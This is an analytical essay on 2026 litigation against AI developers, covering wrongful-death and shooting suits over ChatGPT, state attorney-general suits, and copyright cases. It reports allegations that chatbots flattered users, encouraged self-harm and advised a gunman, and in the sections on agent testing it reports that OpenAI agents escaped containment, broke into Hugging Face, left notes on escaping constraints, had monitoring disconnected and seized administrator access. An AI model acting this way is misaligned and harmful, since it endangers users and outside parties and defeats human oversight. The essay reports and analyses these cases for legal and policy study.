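Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from suits that treat them as the publisher of someone else's content. Social networks have used it to defeat many claims. But a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, and according to National Law Review, the defence is highly unlikely to work.

Even social networks have begun to lose suits over the design of their products. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user and awarded millions of dollars. On 9 June 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff whatever content she saw, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal.

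The verdict is the closest thing AI plaintiffs have to a precedent, but they may have trouble using it. A social media app's design is fairly easy to separate from the videos it shows, but a chatbot's alleged defect is often sycophancy, its tendency to agree with and flatter the user, which shows up only in the words it produces. Because the chatbot produces those words itself, the families have a better answer to a Section 230 defense than social media plaintiffs do, though possibly a worse one to a First Amendment defense.

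#### The First Amendment

AI companies argue that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations as speech, so a court cannot punish a company for them. In Garcia, the judge accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. OpenAI makes the same argument in the Tumbler Ridge cases. *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* (Miller, 2026) suggests that those cases might let American courts settle the question.

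These suits may turn out to be a poor test of the First Amendment defence, because the plaintiffs' main complaint is that OpenAI's staff recognised a danger and didn't call the police. A judge could hold that everything ChatGPT wrote was protected speech and still find that the company should have made the call. The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle for the Raines and the Habibs, whose cases depend on the content of ChatGPT's replies.

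#### Causation and misuse

Courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame a defendant for a suicide unless the defendant could have foreseen it. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death and says that, to the extent anything did, the harm resulted from his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. According to Hindustan Times, the company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he tried to get around its safeguards.

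The 100 referrals could help either side, because they suggest both that the safeguards worked at least some of the time and that the system repeatedly detected that a boy was in danger and kept the conversation going. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, which makes it harder to argue that the failure was unforeseeable. In California, a victim's own fault usually reduces the damages without cancelling them, so OpenAI would owe nothing only if misuse were the whole explanation, or close to it.

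The "unauthorized use" argument also involves the terms of service, the contract users accept when they sign up. A company can use these terms to forbid dangerous uses, limit its liability or require parental permission. But California lets minors cancel most contracts, and a contract with a user who kills someone does not bind the victims. Terms of service are therefore a weak defence where the potential harm to the public is greatest.

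When a user attacks someone else, developers can blame the attacker. Families of victims of the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman. OpenAI replied in October 2026 that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

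The factual-information defence has obvious force, since a library isn't liable when a murderer borrows a chemistry textbook. It works less well against the allegation by one victim's widow that ChatGPT told the gunman an attack would attract more attention if children were among the victims. That looks more like advice than something he might have found in a textbook.

#### A duty to warn about violent users

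American law doesn't usually require a company to protect strangers from someone else's crime. One exception is in California, where psychotherapists must protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. On 29 October, Mark Stacey, the husband of one Tumbler Ridge victim, argued that OpenAI had a similar duty.

OpenAI and Altman responded on 18 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), which relies on the Canadian outlet The Logic, they argue that the duty doesn't apply because neither they nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. They also say that Van Rootselaar's use had fallen from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November, and that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. OpenAI says it had concluded that the case didn't meet its threshold for going to the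 police.

The licensing argument is correct, but it doesn't settle whether courts should create a new duty for companies that review their users' conversations. The missing reference to the school hurts the plaintiffs more. Police who received a warning in June 2025 would have had no specific target to protect, and the attack was eight months away. They might still have visited her or checked whether she had access to guns.

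Much depends on what OpenAI's staff believed at the time. The plaintiffs allege that two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia says the company's leaders rejected the recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Altman has publicly apologised for the company not reporting the account. But Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that politics or public relations affected the decision, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If the suits survive, internal records could show who is right.

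### Discovery

In discovery, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. This may be the most uncomfortable part of a lawsuit for a frontier developer. The Raines could ask for GPT-4o's testing schedule, managers' messages about the launch date, and any objections from safety staff. No federal agency has general power to demand such records before a model's release.

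Courts have ordered OpenAI to hand over users' conversations. In April 2026 a woman sued the company because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within about a week, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had also argued in a copyright case that privacy concerns should block the release of chat logs, and lost. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes an expert who "absolutely" expects similar demands in suits over psychological harm.

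A developer that must produce its records can still try to keep them from the public. OpenAI wants to seal the full history of Van Rootselaar's account, arguing that disclosure could interfere with the Canadian police investigation. The province and school district objected on 16 November that sealing it would hide more than 4,000 pages, and proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, has asked Corley to open the records, and she will also hear that request on 17 December.

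The outcome affects more than these 41 cases. Open records would let other plaintiffs, legislators and rival companies learn from OpenAI's mistakes. If the judge seals them, almost nobody except the plaintiffs' lawyers will know what went wrong.

Discovery may also lead to fewer written warnings about safety. An engineer who writes that a model needs another month of testing is creating evidence for a future plaintiff. A company could respond by taking such warnings more seriously, or by discouraging people from putting them in writing.

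### Settlement, damages and court orders

A developer that loses its motion to dismiss can still settle. Settling appeals to defendants because, as in Garcia, it avoids a trial and leaves the legal questions undecided, so the next family had to start again. But a settlement isn't always easy to reach. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation over Tumbler Ridge, according to a CTV News headline on Weichel's story.

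A plaintiff who wins at trial will most likely receive money. If all 41 Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs won $50 million each, which is a generous assumption, OpenAI would owe about $2 billion. That is less than 1% of the $300 billion valuation that the Raines cited in 2025, so the loss would be painful but the company would survive it.

The total could grow because so many people use ChatGPT while in distress. Hindustan Times cites OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of users have conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. Only a tiny fraction of them will die or sue, but a few large verdicts could persuade many other families to file suits, and OpenAI would then have to weigh the cost of thousands of cases instead of dozens.

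Courts can also order a company to change what it does. In the stalking case, the San Francisco judge told OpenAI to keep the former boyfriend's account blocked. OpenAI had suspended the account a day before the woman sued, so the order only stopped the company from restoring it, and it affected a single user. The safeguards that the Raines want would affect far more people.

OpenAI has already changed some products without a court order. It has added parental alerts, and it removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

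### How close the suits come to catastrophic risk

The Raines' account of the GPT-4o launch involves two practices that guard against catastrophic risk, testing a model before release and holding it back until the tests are finished. If managers did overrule their safety staff to beat Google, they might do the same with a model that could help build a biological weapon. A verdict that punished them for rushing would give executives a reason to listen to safety staff next time.

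But the Raines would have to connect the shortened testing to Adam's death, so the relevant tests are those that would have revealed how the model treats suicidal teenagers in long conversations. OpenAI could improve these and spend nothing more on tests for dangerous biological knowledge, because no plaintiff in the case could complain about their absence. Weil's proposed punitive damages would also give OpenAI little reason to add such tests. The damages would be small in a case like this, since making a chatbot less sycophantic probably does little to prevent a catastrophe.

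The Tumbler Ridge suits are more relevant to safety, although the plaintiffs say less about how OpenAI tests its models. They concern a user whom the company identified as dangerous, banned, failed to keep out and never reported. A developer needs much the same system to stop someone using its model to plan a biological attack: software that flags the conversation, staff who can judge it, a way to keep the user from opening another account, and a rule for when to call the authorities. If Corley recognises a duty to warn, developers will have a financial reason to improve all of these.

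The plaintiffs have a case because OpenAI looked at the account and recorded what it saw. A ruling that makes developers liable only for threats they actually know about could therefore make things worse, by giving them a reason to look less often. A duty that also covers what a developer *should* have noticed would remove that incentive, but judges would then have to decide how closely a company must watch hundreds of millions of private conversations.

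These cases also leave a clear trail, which a catastrophe might not. The plaintiffs know who died, which account was involved and which company ran the model, and OpenAI has the messages. If terrorists released a pathogen, investigators might never find out which chatbot they had consulted. The terrorists might have used several, or run an open model on their own computers, where no company would have a record.

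## Suits by state attorneys general and claims over autonomous agents

Unlike the families suing OpenAI, a state attorney general usually doesn't have to tie the company's conduct to a death or an injury. A state can therefore sue over something like the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without physically hurting anyone. At least ten states have sued OpenAI since June 2026. Nine of the suits are mainly about what ChatGPT does to its users, while the tenth, which California filed on 16 November, is about how OpenAI tests its agents.

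### What a state can do that a family can't

State consumer-protection laws ban unfair and deceptive business practices, and attorneys general can enforce them without an injured client. Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act applies "whether or not a person has in fact been misled, deceived, or damaged" (Iowa Legislature, *Iowa Code 2021, Section 714.16*, 2021). A state therefore avoids much of the causation problem that the families face in their cases, at least until it seeks damages as well as penalties.

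Penalties accrue per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each one, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of those incidents as a violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant, a tiny sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million customers who had each seen a misleading safety claim, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The fine therefore depends more on how many people a company misled than on how dangerous its conduct was.

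An attorney general can also demand records before suing, whereas a family generally has to file a complaint first. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face breach. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, the subpoena covers board members as well as staff, and the state is seeking anything about OpenAI's use of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and the names of employees who raised safety concerns. The demand for names could discourage employees from putting warnings in writing even more than ordinary discovery does.

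States can pool this work. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by The Innovation Attorney, explains that one attorney general leads, serves a single subpoena and shares the evidence with the others. A coalition served such a subpoena on OpenAI on 12 June, a month before the breach.

OpenAI can still resist subpoenas. California alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A state that considers an answer inadequate must ask a judge to compel a better one, or sue and seek the records in discovery.

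The longest-lasting remedy a state can win is an injunction, a court order that controls a company's future conduct. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, compared the OpenAI suits with those over tobacco and opioids, according to KSCJ's *Iowa joins other states with a lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The comparison is encouraging for the states because the 1998 tobacco settlement still restricts how cigarette companies advertise.

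Some states have hired private firms to help. Steven Blankinship, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, asked for approval to hire Kibler Fowler & Cave for the OpenAI investigation on a contingent fee, under which the firm's pay depends on the outcome. This lets a small state take on a very rich company. But lawyers paid out of the money they recover may push harder for penalties than for rules on testing, which earn them nothing.

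### Florida and the eight states

Florida sued first, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) brings ten counts against OpenAI and names Sam Altman personally. Four counts rely on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (conduct that harms the health or safety of the wider community). Florida seeks damages and up to $10,000 per wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

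OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", but Florida alleges in its complaint that the chatbot encouraged self-harm and gave advice on murder. Florida also accuses the company of undermining safety for profit while falsely claiming that its safety testing was adequate.

In one passage of its complaint, Florida alleges that OpenAI knew, by its own account, that its technology might cause human extinction, and that it could have made a safer product by listening to its scientists and keeping the safety research teams it dissolved. But the injuries in the complaint are suicide, violence, addiction and cognitive decline, and the most detailed order Florida requests concerns data from children under 13. Florida also asks the court to stop every unfair practice in the complaint, which could cover inadequate testing, though a judge would have to decide what testing is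 adequate.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately in their own courts but share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida has also sued, so OpenAI must defend similar claims in nine state court systems, and no single judge could dispose of them all.

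All eight states suing OpenAI invoke consumer-protection law. The states also allege public nuisance. Nebraska also sues under its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, and West Virginia has sued eight separate OpenAI entities, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Montana brings claims under state privacy law.

The main charge is again that OpenAI promised safety it didn't deliver. The states cite its age ratings and its largely abandoned non-profit status. They also say it never fulfilled a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. That pledge has the most to do with catastrophic risk, but it fits consumer law awkwardly, because the states may have to show that it mattered to people deciding whether to use ChatGPT.

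A deception claim is also easy to address, because a company that exaggerated its safety work can either do more of it or claim less. California's SB 53 limits the second option by requiring safety frameworks, and an attorney general can compare each commitment in them with the company's conduct.

The states want penalties, damages, clearer warnings and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users. Some also want OpenAI to delete data it took unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. OpenAI replied that it had introduced age-specific protections and would keep improving them.

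Two demands are much more ambitious. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Arkansas asks its court to halt testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. The demands also include a ban on developing models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Nobody has an accepted test for such alignment, and a county judge in Arkansas may hesitate to treat what OpenAI told local customers as grounds for supervising research in San Francisco, though a national safety law might well contain something similar. These are opening demands, and the states could trade them away for money and child-safety measures.

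Kobach thinks it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 AI bills have not even had a committee vote, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). He and his colleagues are openly using the courts in place of a federal statute.

### Iowa's count over agent testing

Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's petition includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In that count, Iowa asks the court to decide whether the testing itself was unlawful, which makes it the most safety-relevant claim among the eight suits. Other states mention the Hugging Face breach as further evidence that OpenAI is unsafe or dishonest.

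In an August letter to Altman, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues accused OpenAI of running its agents without the software that normally blocks dangerous hacking, and of failing to confirm that the test environment was sealed. They also alleged that there had been warnings, saying that one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that someone or something had disconnected the monitoring systems in earlier tests.

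The letter's signatories told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records and protect whistleblowers. They also told it to stop testing its models' ability to carry out complex cyberattacks until it could show it had such tests under control. The letter was not legally binding, though destroying the records could now bring court sanctions. Six of the eight states that sued in October had signed it.

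If the count relies on Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act, the state may struggle to show that the Act applies. It covers unfair or deceptive practices "in connection with the lease, sale, or advertisement of any merchandise", but OpenAI wasn't selling anything to Hugging Face when its agents broke in, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Iowa's best answer may be that OpenAI concealed its poor testing from ChatGPT customers. That could work, but the claim would again be about misleading customers rather than dangerous testing, and OpenAI could then answer it with a disclosure. A public nuisance claim avoids the problem because it doesn't require a sale.

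A court would also need to choose the remedy carefully, because testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack is one way to assess catastrophic risk. If the court banned the tests but let OpenAI keep training and releasing models, the company would know less about how dangerous they were. A better order would require OpenAI to contain and monitor its agents, with an outside expert checking, and would suspend the tests only until it had done so. The wording of the August letter is compatible with that approach, as is Arkansas's demand.

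### California's case

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly concerns agent testing. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during experiments, told the public that it kept those experiments under strict control, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face that agents had already escaped. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The complaint also describes a swarm of agents that gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

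California brings two claims, one under its Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state can use it to challenge both the misleading statements and the intrusions. The public nuisance claim is about the danger to everyone with a computer connected to the internet. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. California wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

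Nuisance claims are risky because state courts have treated them differently. A California appeal court upheld the use of nuisance law in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's supreme court rejected it in 2021 and threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. California's case against OpenAI may be easier than either in one respect, because the paint and opioid companies sold products that other people then used, while OpenAI ran the agents itself.

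Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint says that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but that could include minor lapses as well as break-ins. The number is still higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), so the state's investigation has already given the public new information about containment.

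OpenAI replies that California is singling it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins by their own systems. That hardly excuses OpenAI, but an injunction would bind no other lab, so its rivals could go on testing as before unless they feared being sued next.

OpenAI also says it has strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions since the July breach, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). By that account, California's suit can't have prompted this work. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

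### What the victims of an escaped agent could claim

Hugging Face has the clearest private claim. The August letter identifies other potential plaintiffs, including an infrastructure provider whose equipment the agents used as a launchpad and four unnamed services the agents entered with logins found online. California's complaint adds foreign government databases.

The plaintiff would most naturally sue for negligence, arguing that a reasonable developer would have sealed the environment and watched the agents. California's allegations are in effect a list of the precautions OpenAI missed. But courts often refuse compensation in negligence when the defendant caused a stranger purely financial harm, and the cost of investigating a break-in and rebuilding servers may count as such harm.

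The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets hacking victims sue for such costs if they reach $5,000 in a year. But it generally requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally and without permission. OpenAI would say that none of its staff intended the agents to enter Hugging Face. The plaintiff could reply that OpenAI had told the agents to pursue advanced attacks and should be held responsible for the target they found. Courts haven't settled whose intention counts when software chooses the target. The Act also excludes claims for negligent software design, which may be the most accurate description of what went wrong.

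Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activity would avoid the arguments over precautions and intent. Weil wants courts to extend it to some AI development, but the Hugging Face breach is a poor first case. The doctrine is meant for activities that stay highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care, and California says OpenAI didn't take such care. Courts have also developed the doctrine mainly around physical harm, such as injuries from blasting. An agent that disabled a hospital's computers would make a stronger case.

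The Associated Press report on California's suit mentions suits by other states but none by Hugging Face. The company has reasons not to sue. Its business depends on AI developers using its platform, and OpenAI has published open models there. A suit would let OpenAI's lawyers examine Hugging Face's own security, and any award might be worth less than a good relationship with a leading developer. A foreign government has diplomatic reasons for restraint. Either might accept a private payment, which would leave no public record or precedent.

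State suits have a substantial advantage in that an attorney general doesn't depend on the victim's business relationship with the developer. The organisations most exposed to escaped agents may often be the developers' suppliers, customers and partners, which may be reluctant to sue.

### The promises to Delaware and California

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have also had authority over OpenAI since before the breach, because it began as a Delaware non-profit based in California and both states supervise charities. OpenAI needed them not to object to its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). They agreed in October 2025 in return for commitments on governance and safety.

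The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. In safety and security decisions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra precautions, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

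As written, the commitments are very close to a legal duty to hold back a dangerous model. Either attorney general could ask a court to enforce them, or use the state's general authority over charities against directors who neglect the mission. Other states probably can't enforce the commitments, though Arizona's suit includes OpenAI's alleged departure from its mission as part of its case against the company.

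Enforcement would be easiest if OpenAI abolished the committee or ignored its decision. It would be much harder if the committee met, considered a risky model and approved it, because a judge would be reluctant to second-guess its view of the risk. The committee also depends on what the company tells it, so if OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, the committee could hardly have stopped the attack in time.

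California's suit names the Foundation as a defendant, but its cover page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. Bonta may have thought it easier to challenge the testing directly than to prove that a board had broken a governance promise.

### What the Meta settlement suggests

The states' recent success against Meta helps explain why so many have sued OpenAI. In August 2026, Meta reached what Bernard and Hendrix call a landmark settlement over teenagers' use of social media. The October suits repeat much of the case against Meta, including allegations that the company designed its product to make users dependent and took children's data without proper consent.

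States can therefore get one of the world's richest technology companies to settle over how it treats young users. It took years, as dozens of states had begun suing Meta in October 2023. At the same pace, the October suits against OpenAI would settle in the summer of 2029. The models in the complaints would be long obsolete by then, so an injunction would have to be general enough to cover their successors.

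Meta's competitors also affected the deal, part of which "hinges on its rivals", according to the headline of an article that Bernard and Hendrix link to. OpenAI could make a similar argument about agent testing, where precautions take time and every leading developer is in a hurry.

The subject of the Meta settlement matters more for catastrophic risk than its size. Most of the October claims are about children, and OpenAI could offer to settle by expanding its existing parental controls and age protections. If it did, Iowa would have to decide whether to accept the offer or keep litigating, perhaps alone, over how OpenAI contains its agents.

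## Copyright suits

Authors have obtained a $1.5 billion settlement from Anthropic, while bereaved families and state governments are still waiting for their first judgment against OpenAI. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, of the federal court in San Francisco, gave final approval to the authors' settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic on 20 July 2026. It is the largest known settlement of a US copyright case, according to *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* in The Indian Express.

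### Why copyright produced the first big payment

US copyright law lets an author whose book a company copies seek statutory damages without proving a lost sale. The court chooses an amount for each work within limits set by Congress, usually $750 to $30,000. For wilful infringement the maximum rises to $150,000 per work, which Anthropic risked at trial, according to *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5B copyright settlement* (Hamit, 2026).

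The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). That works out at about $3,100 a book before legal fees. At other amounts, the same books would have cost Anthropic far less or far more:

| Damages per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|
| $750 (legal minimum) | $362 million |
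| About $3,100 (settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (usual maximum) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.3 billion |

Anthropic agreed to pay about 2% of the $72.3 billion maximum. If it could have paid a verdict that large, even a 2.1% chance of one would have made settling cheaper. Anthropic had saved more than 7 million pirated books, so the potential damages may have been higher. The Indian Express puts them in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The settlement covers far fewer than 7 million books, partly because statutory damages generally require a registered copyright.

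The authors could also sue as a class, because Anthropic had done much the same thing to each of them. The families suing OpenAI have their cases before the same judge, but each family has to prove how ChatGPT affected one particular person. In Shavell's terms, a class action over copied books gives the developer a high chance of being held liable (q), for a harm on which Congress has already set damages.

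Copyright owners are also well organised. The New York Times has paid for almost three years of litigation against OpenAI. In Germany, the society GEMA collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, and sues on their behalf. Fees give lawyers a reason to take these cases. In Bartz, Martínez-Olguín awarded the authors' lawyers more than $101 million, though they had asked for $187.5 million.

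### What the judge held about training and piracy

The central issue in the case was fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission, depending on factors such as the copying's purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use. He called the training "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to reading books, remembering their themes and style, and writing something new, according to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026).

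Alsup ruled against Anthropic over its "central library", where it kept pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them. He held that keeping this library was a separate use that transformed nothing and displaced sales. He did not decide whether a company may pirate a book purely to train on it.

Anthropic therefore agreed to pay the $1.5 billion because of how it obtained and kept the books. Buying one copy of each at $30 would have cost about $14.5 million, or 1% of the settlement, and under Alsup's ruling Anthropic could then have trained the same model on them.

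According to the settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments were expected in the week of 23 November and would cover about 70% of each award. Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing. Alsup's ruling on training does not bind the judges in other cases.

### The cases still undecided

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations have joined it. Both sides have asked the judge in New York for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, but the judge had not ruled by early November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works. If the court counted each work separately and found that all of them qualified, the minimum damages of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion.

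The Justice Department sided with OpenAI on 1 September, arguing that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026). Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, considers training probably lawful, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. OpenAI could therefore win on training and still owe money for ChatGPT's answers.

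Not every court has accepted Alsup's view of training. At the end of September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, and it ruled against the developer, Ross Intelligence. The start-up had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions to build a competing legal research tool, according to The Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026). The Times' case is outside the Third Circuit, and ChatGPT doesn't copy a newspaper's business as directly as Ross's tool copied Thomson Reuters'. But the Times can use the decision to argue that fair use should give less protection to substitutes for the original.

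In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA and against OpenAI over song lyrics used to train ChatGPT. OpenAI is appealing. It says the court misunderstood how models work, because models learn statistical patterns and don't store retrievable copies (Deutschlandfunk, *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten*, 2026). On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. The court treated songs memorised in the model as copies and also upheld claims over training in the United States, according to DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO*. Suno can appeal.

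The EU's highest court may rule more favourably for developers. On 3 November Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave a non-binding opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He said that EU law generally permits training on copyrighted material unless the owner opts out. But he would hold a chatbot's provider responsible for infringing answers if the provider lacked credible and effective measures to prevent them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*.

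Courts in India and Canada have refused to let OpenAI avoid suits by pointing to its American operations. The Delhi High Court accepted jurisdiction in July but declined to restrict ChatGPT before trial, according to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026). In November the Ontario Court of Appeal rejected OpenAI's argument that a case brought by a group of Canadian news publishers belonged in the United States, and let them sue in Canada (Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala, *Goliath v. Goliath*, 2026). In the Tumbler Ridge suits, however, OpenAI is arguing that Canada is the better place to hear them.

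Copyright pressure is fairly durable because an act of Congress provides for statutory damages, copyright owners have the money to sue, and a victory for OpenAI in New York would not end the cases abroad. Developers could still end up owing nothing for training on copyrighted works, as opposed to pirating them.

### What developers changed

The clearest change is in where developers get their data. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files it still has, according to HotHardware's *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*. Other developers now have a reason to buy books. Anthropic had bought some before Alsup ruled, so his decision can't explain all of its purchases.

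Developers also pay for licences. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* quotes David Buttle, founder of a publishers' licensing coalition, as saying that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral have all signed deals with publishers. Lawsuits make these deals more attractive, but developers also need current articles for chatbots that answer questions about the news.

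The third change is in what models will write. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behavior, prohibits them from reproducing copyrighted text. Google says it provides controls that let publishers opt out of its AI uses.

### Does any of this reduce catastrophic risk?

Copyright suits mostly don't limit what AI developers build. Training on a licensed virology textbook gives a model the same knowledge of viruses as training on a pirated copy, and destroying Anthropic's pirated library leaves Claude's abilities unchanged. Copyright owners generally want payment for the use of their work, and once a developer pays them, they have no further reason to object to what it builds.

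Training-data disclosure is a possible exception. The European Publishers Council argues in *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026) that its members can't enforce their rights without knowing which articles developers used, and it wants more transparency under the EU's AI Act. Safety researchers could also use this information to check whether a model had trained on dangerous biology papers or on the questions in a test of its abilities. But a publisher mainly needs to know whose work the developer copied. A list of websites would often show this without telling a researcher much about the model, and data that lawyers inspect under a confidentiality order wouldn't reach researchers.

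In discovery documents unsealed in the Times' case, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called OpenAI's products an "existential threat" to publishers. Microsoft's figures show that readers click through to the Times and the Daily News 83% to 93% less often from its Copilot chatbot than from its search engine, according to Digiday. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’* reports that when a researcher told OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a way around the Times' paywall, Brockman replied "ah nice".

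These records matter in a copyright case because fair use depends partly on harm to the market. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons have no bearing on that harm, so the Times would struggle to obtain any records OpenAI has of them. The case does show that a determined plaintiff can obtain candid messages from a frontier developer's top executives, which is encouraging for anyone suing over safety.

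A $1.5 billion payment might reduce spending on safety research or on computing power for the next model, but there is no public evidence of either. Building filters for song lyrics takes engineers' time away from building filters for pathogens, although some of the skills carry over. If the Times won its claim that training on its articles infringes copyright, licensing costs could slow every developer that depends on news articles. That would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and the richest companies could still pay.

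### Firm limits for copyright, weaker ones for health

Two families suing OpenAI cite copyright as evidence of what the company could have done for their children. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old former Amazon engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after coming off her medication. Her parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 27 October. They allege that GPT-4o planned the withdrawal without a doctor's approval and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. She expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, according to a New York Times review of her messages cited in Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026).

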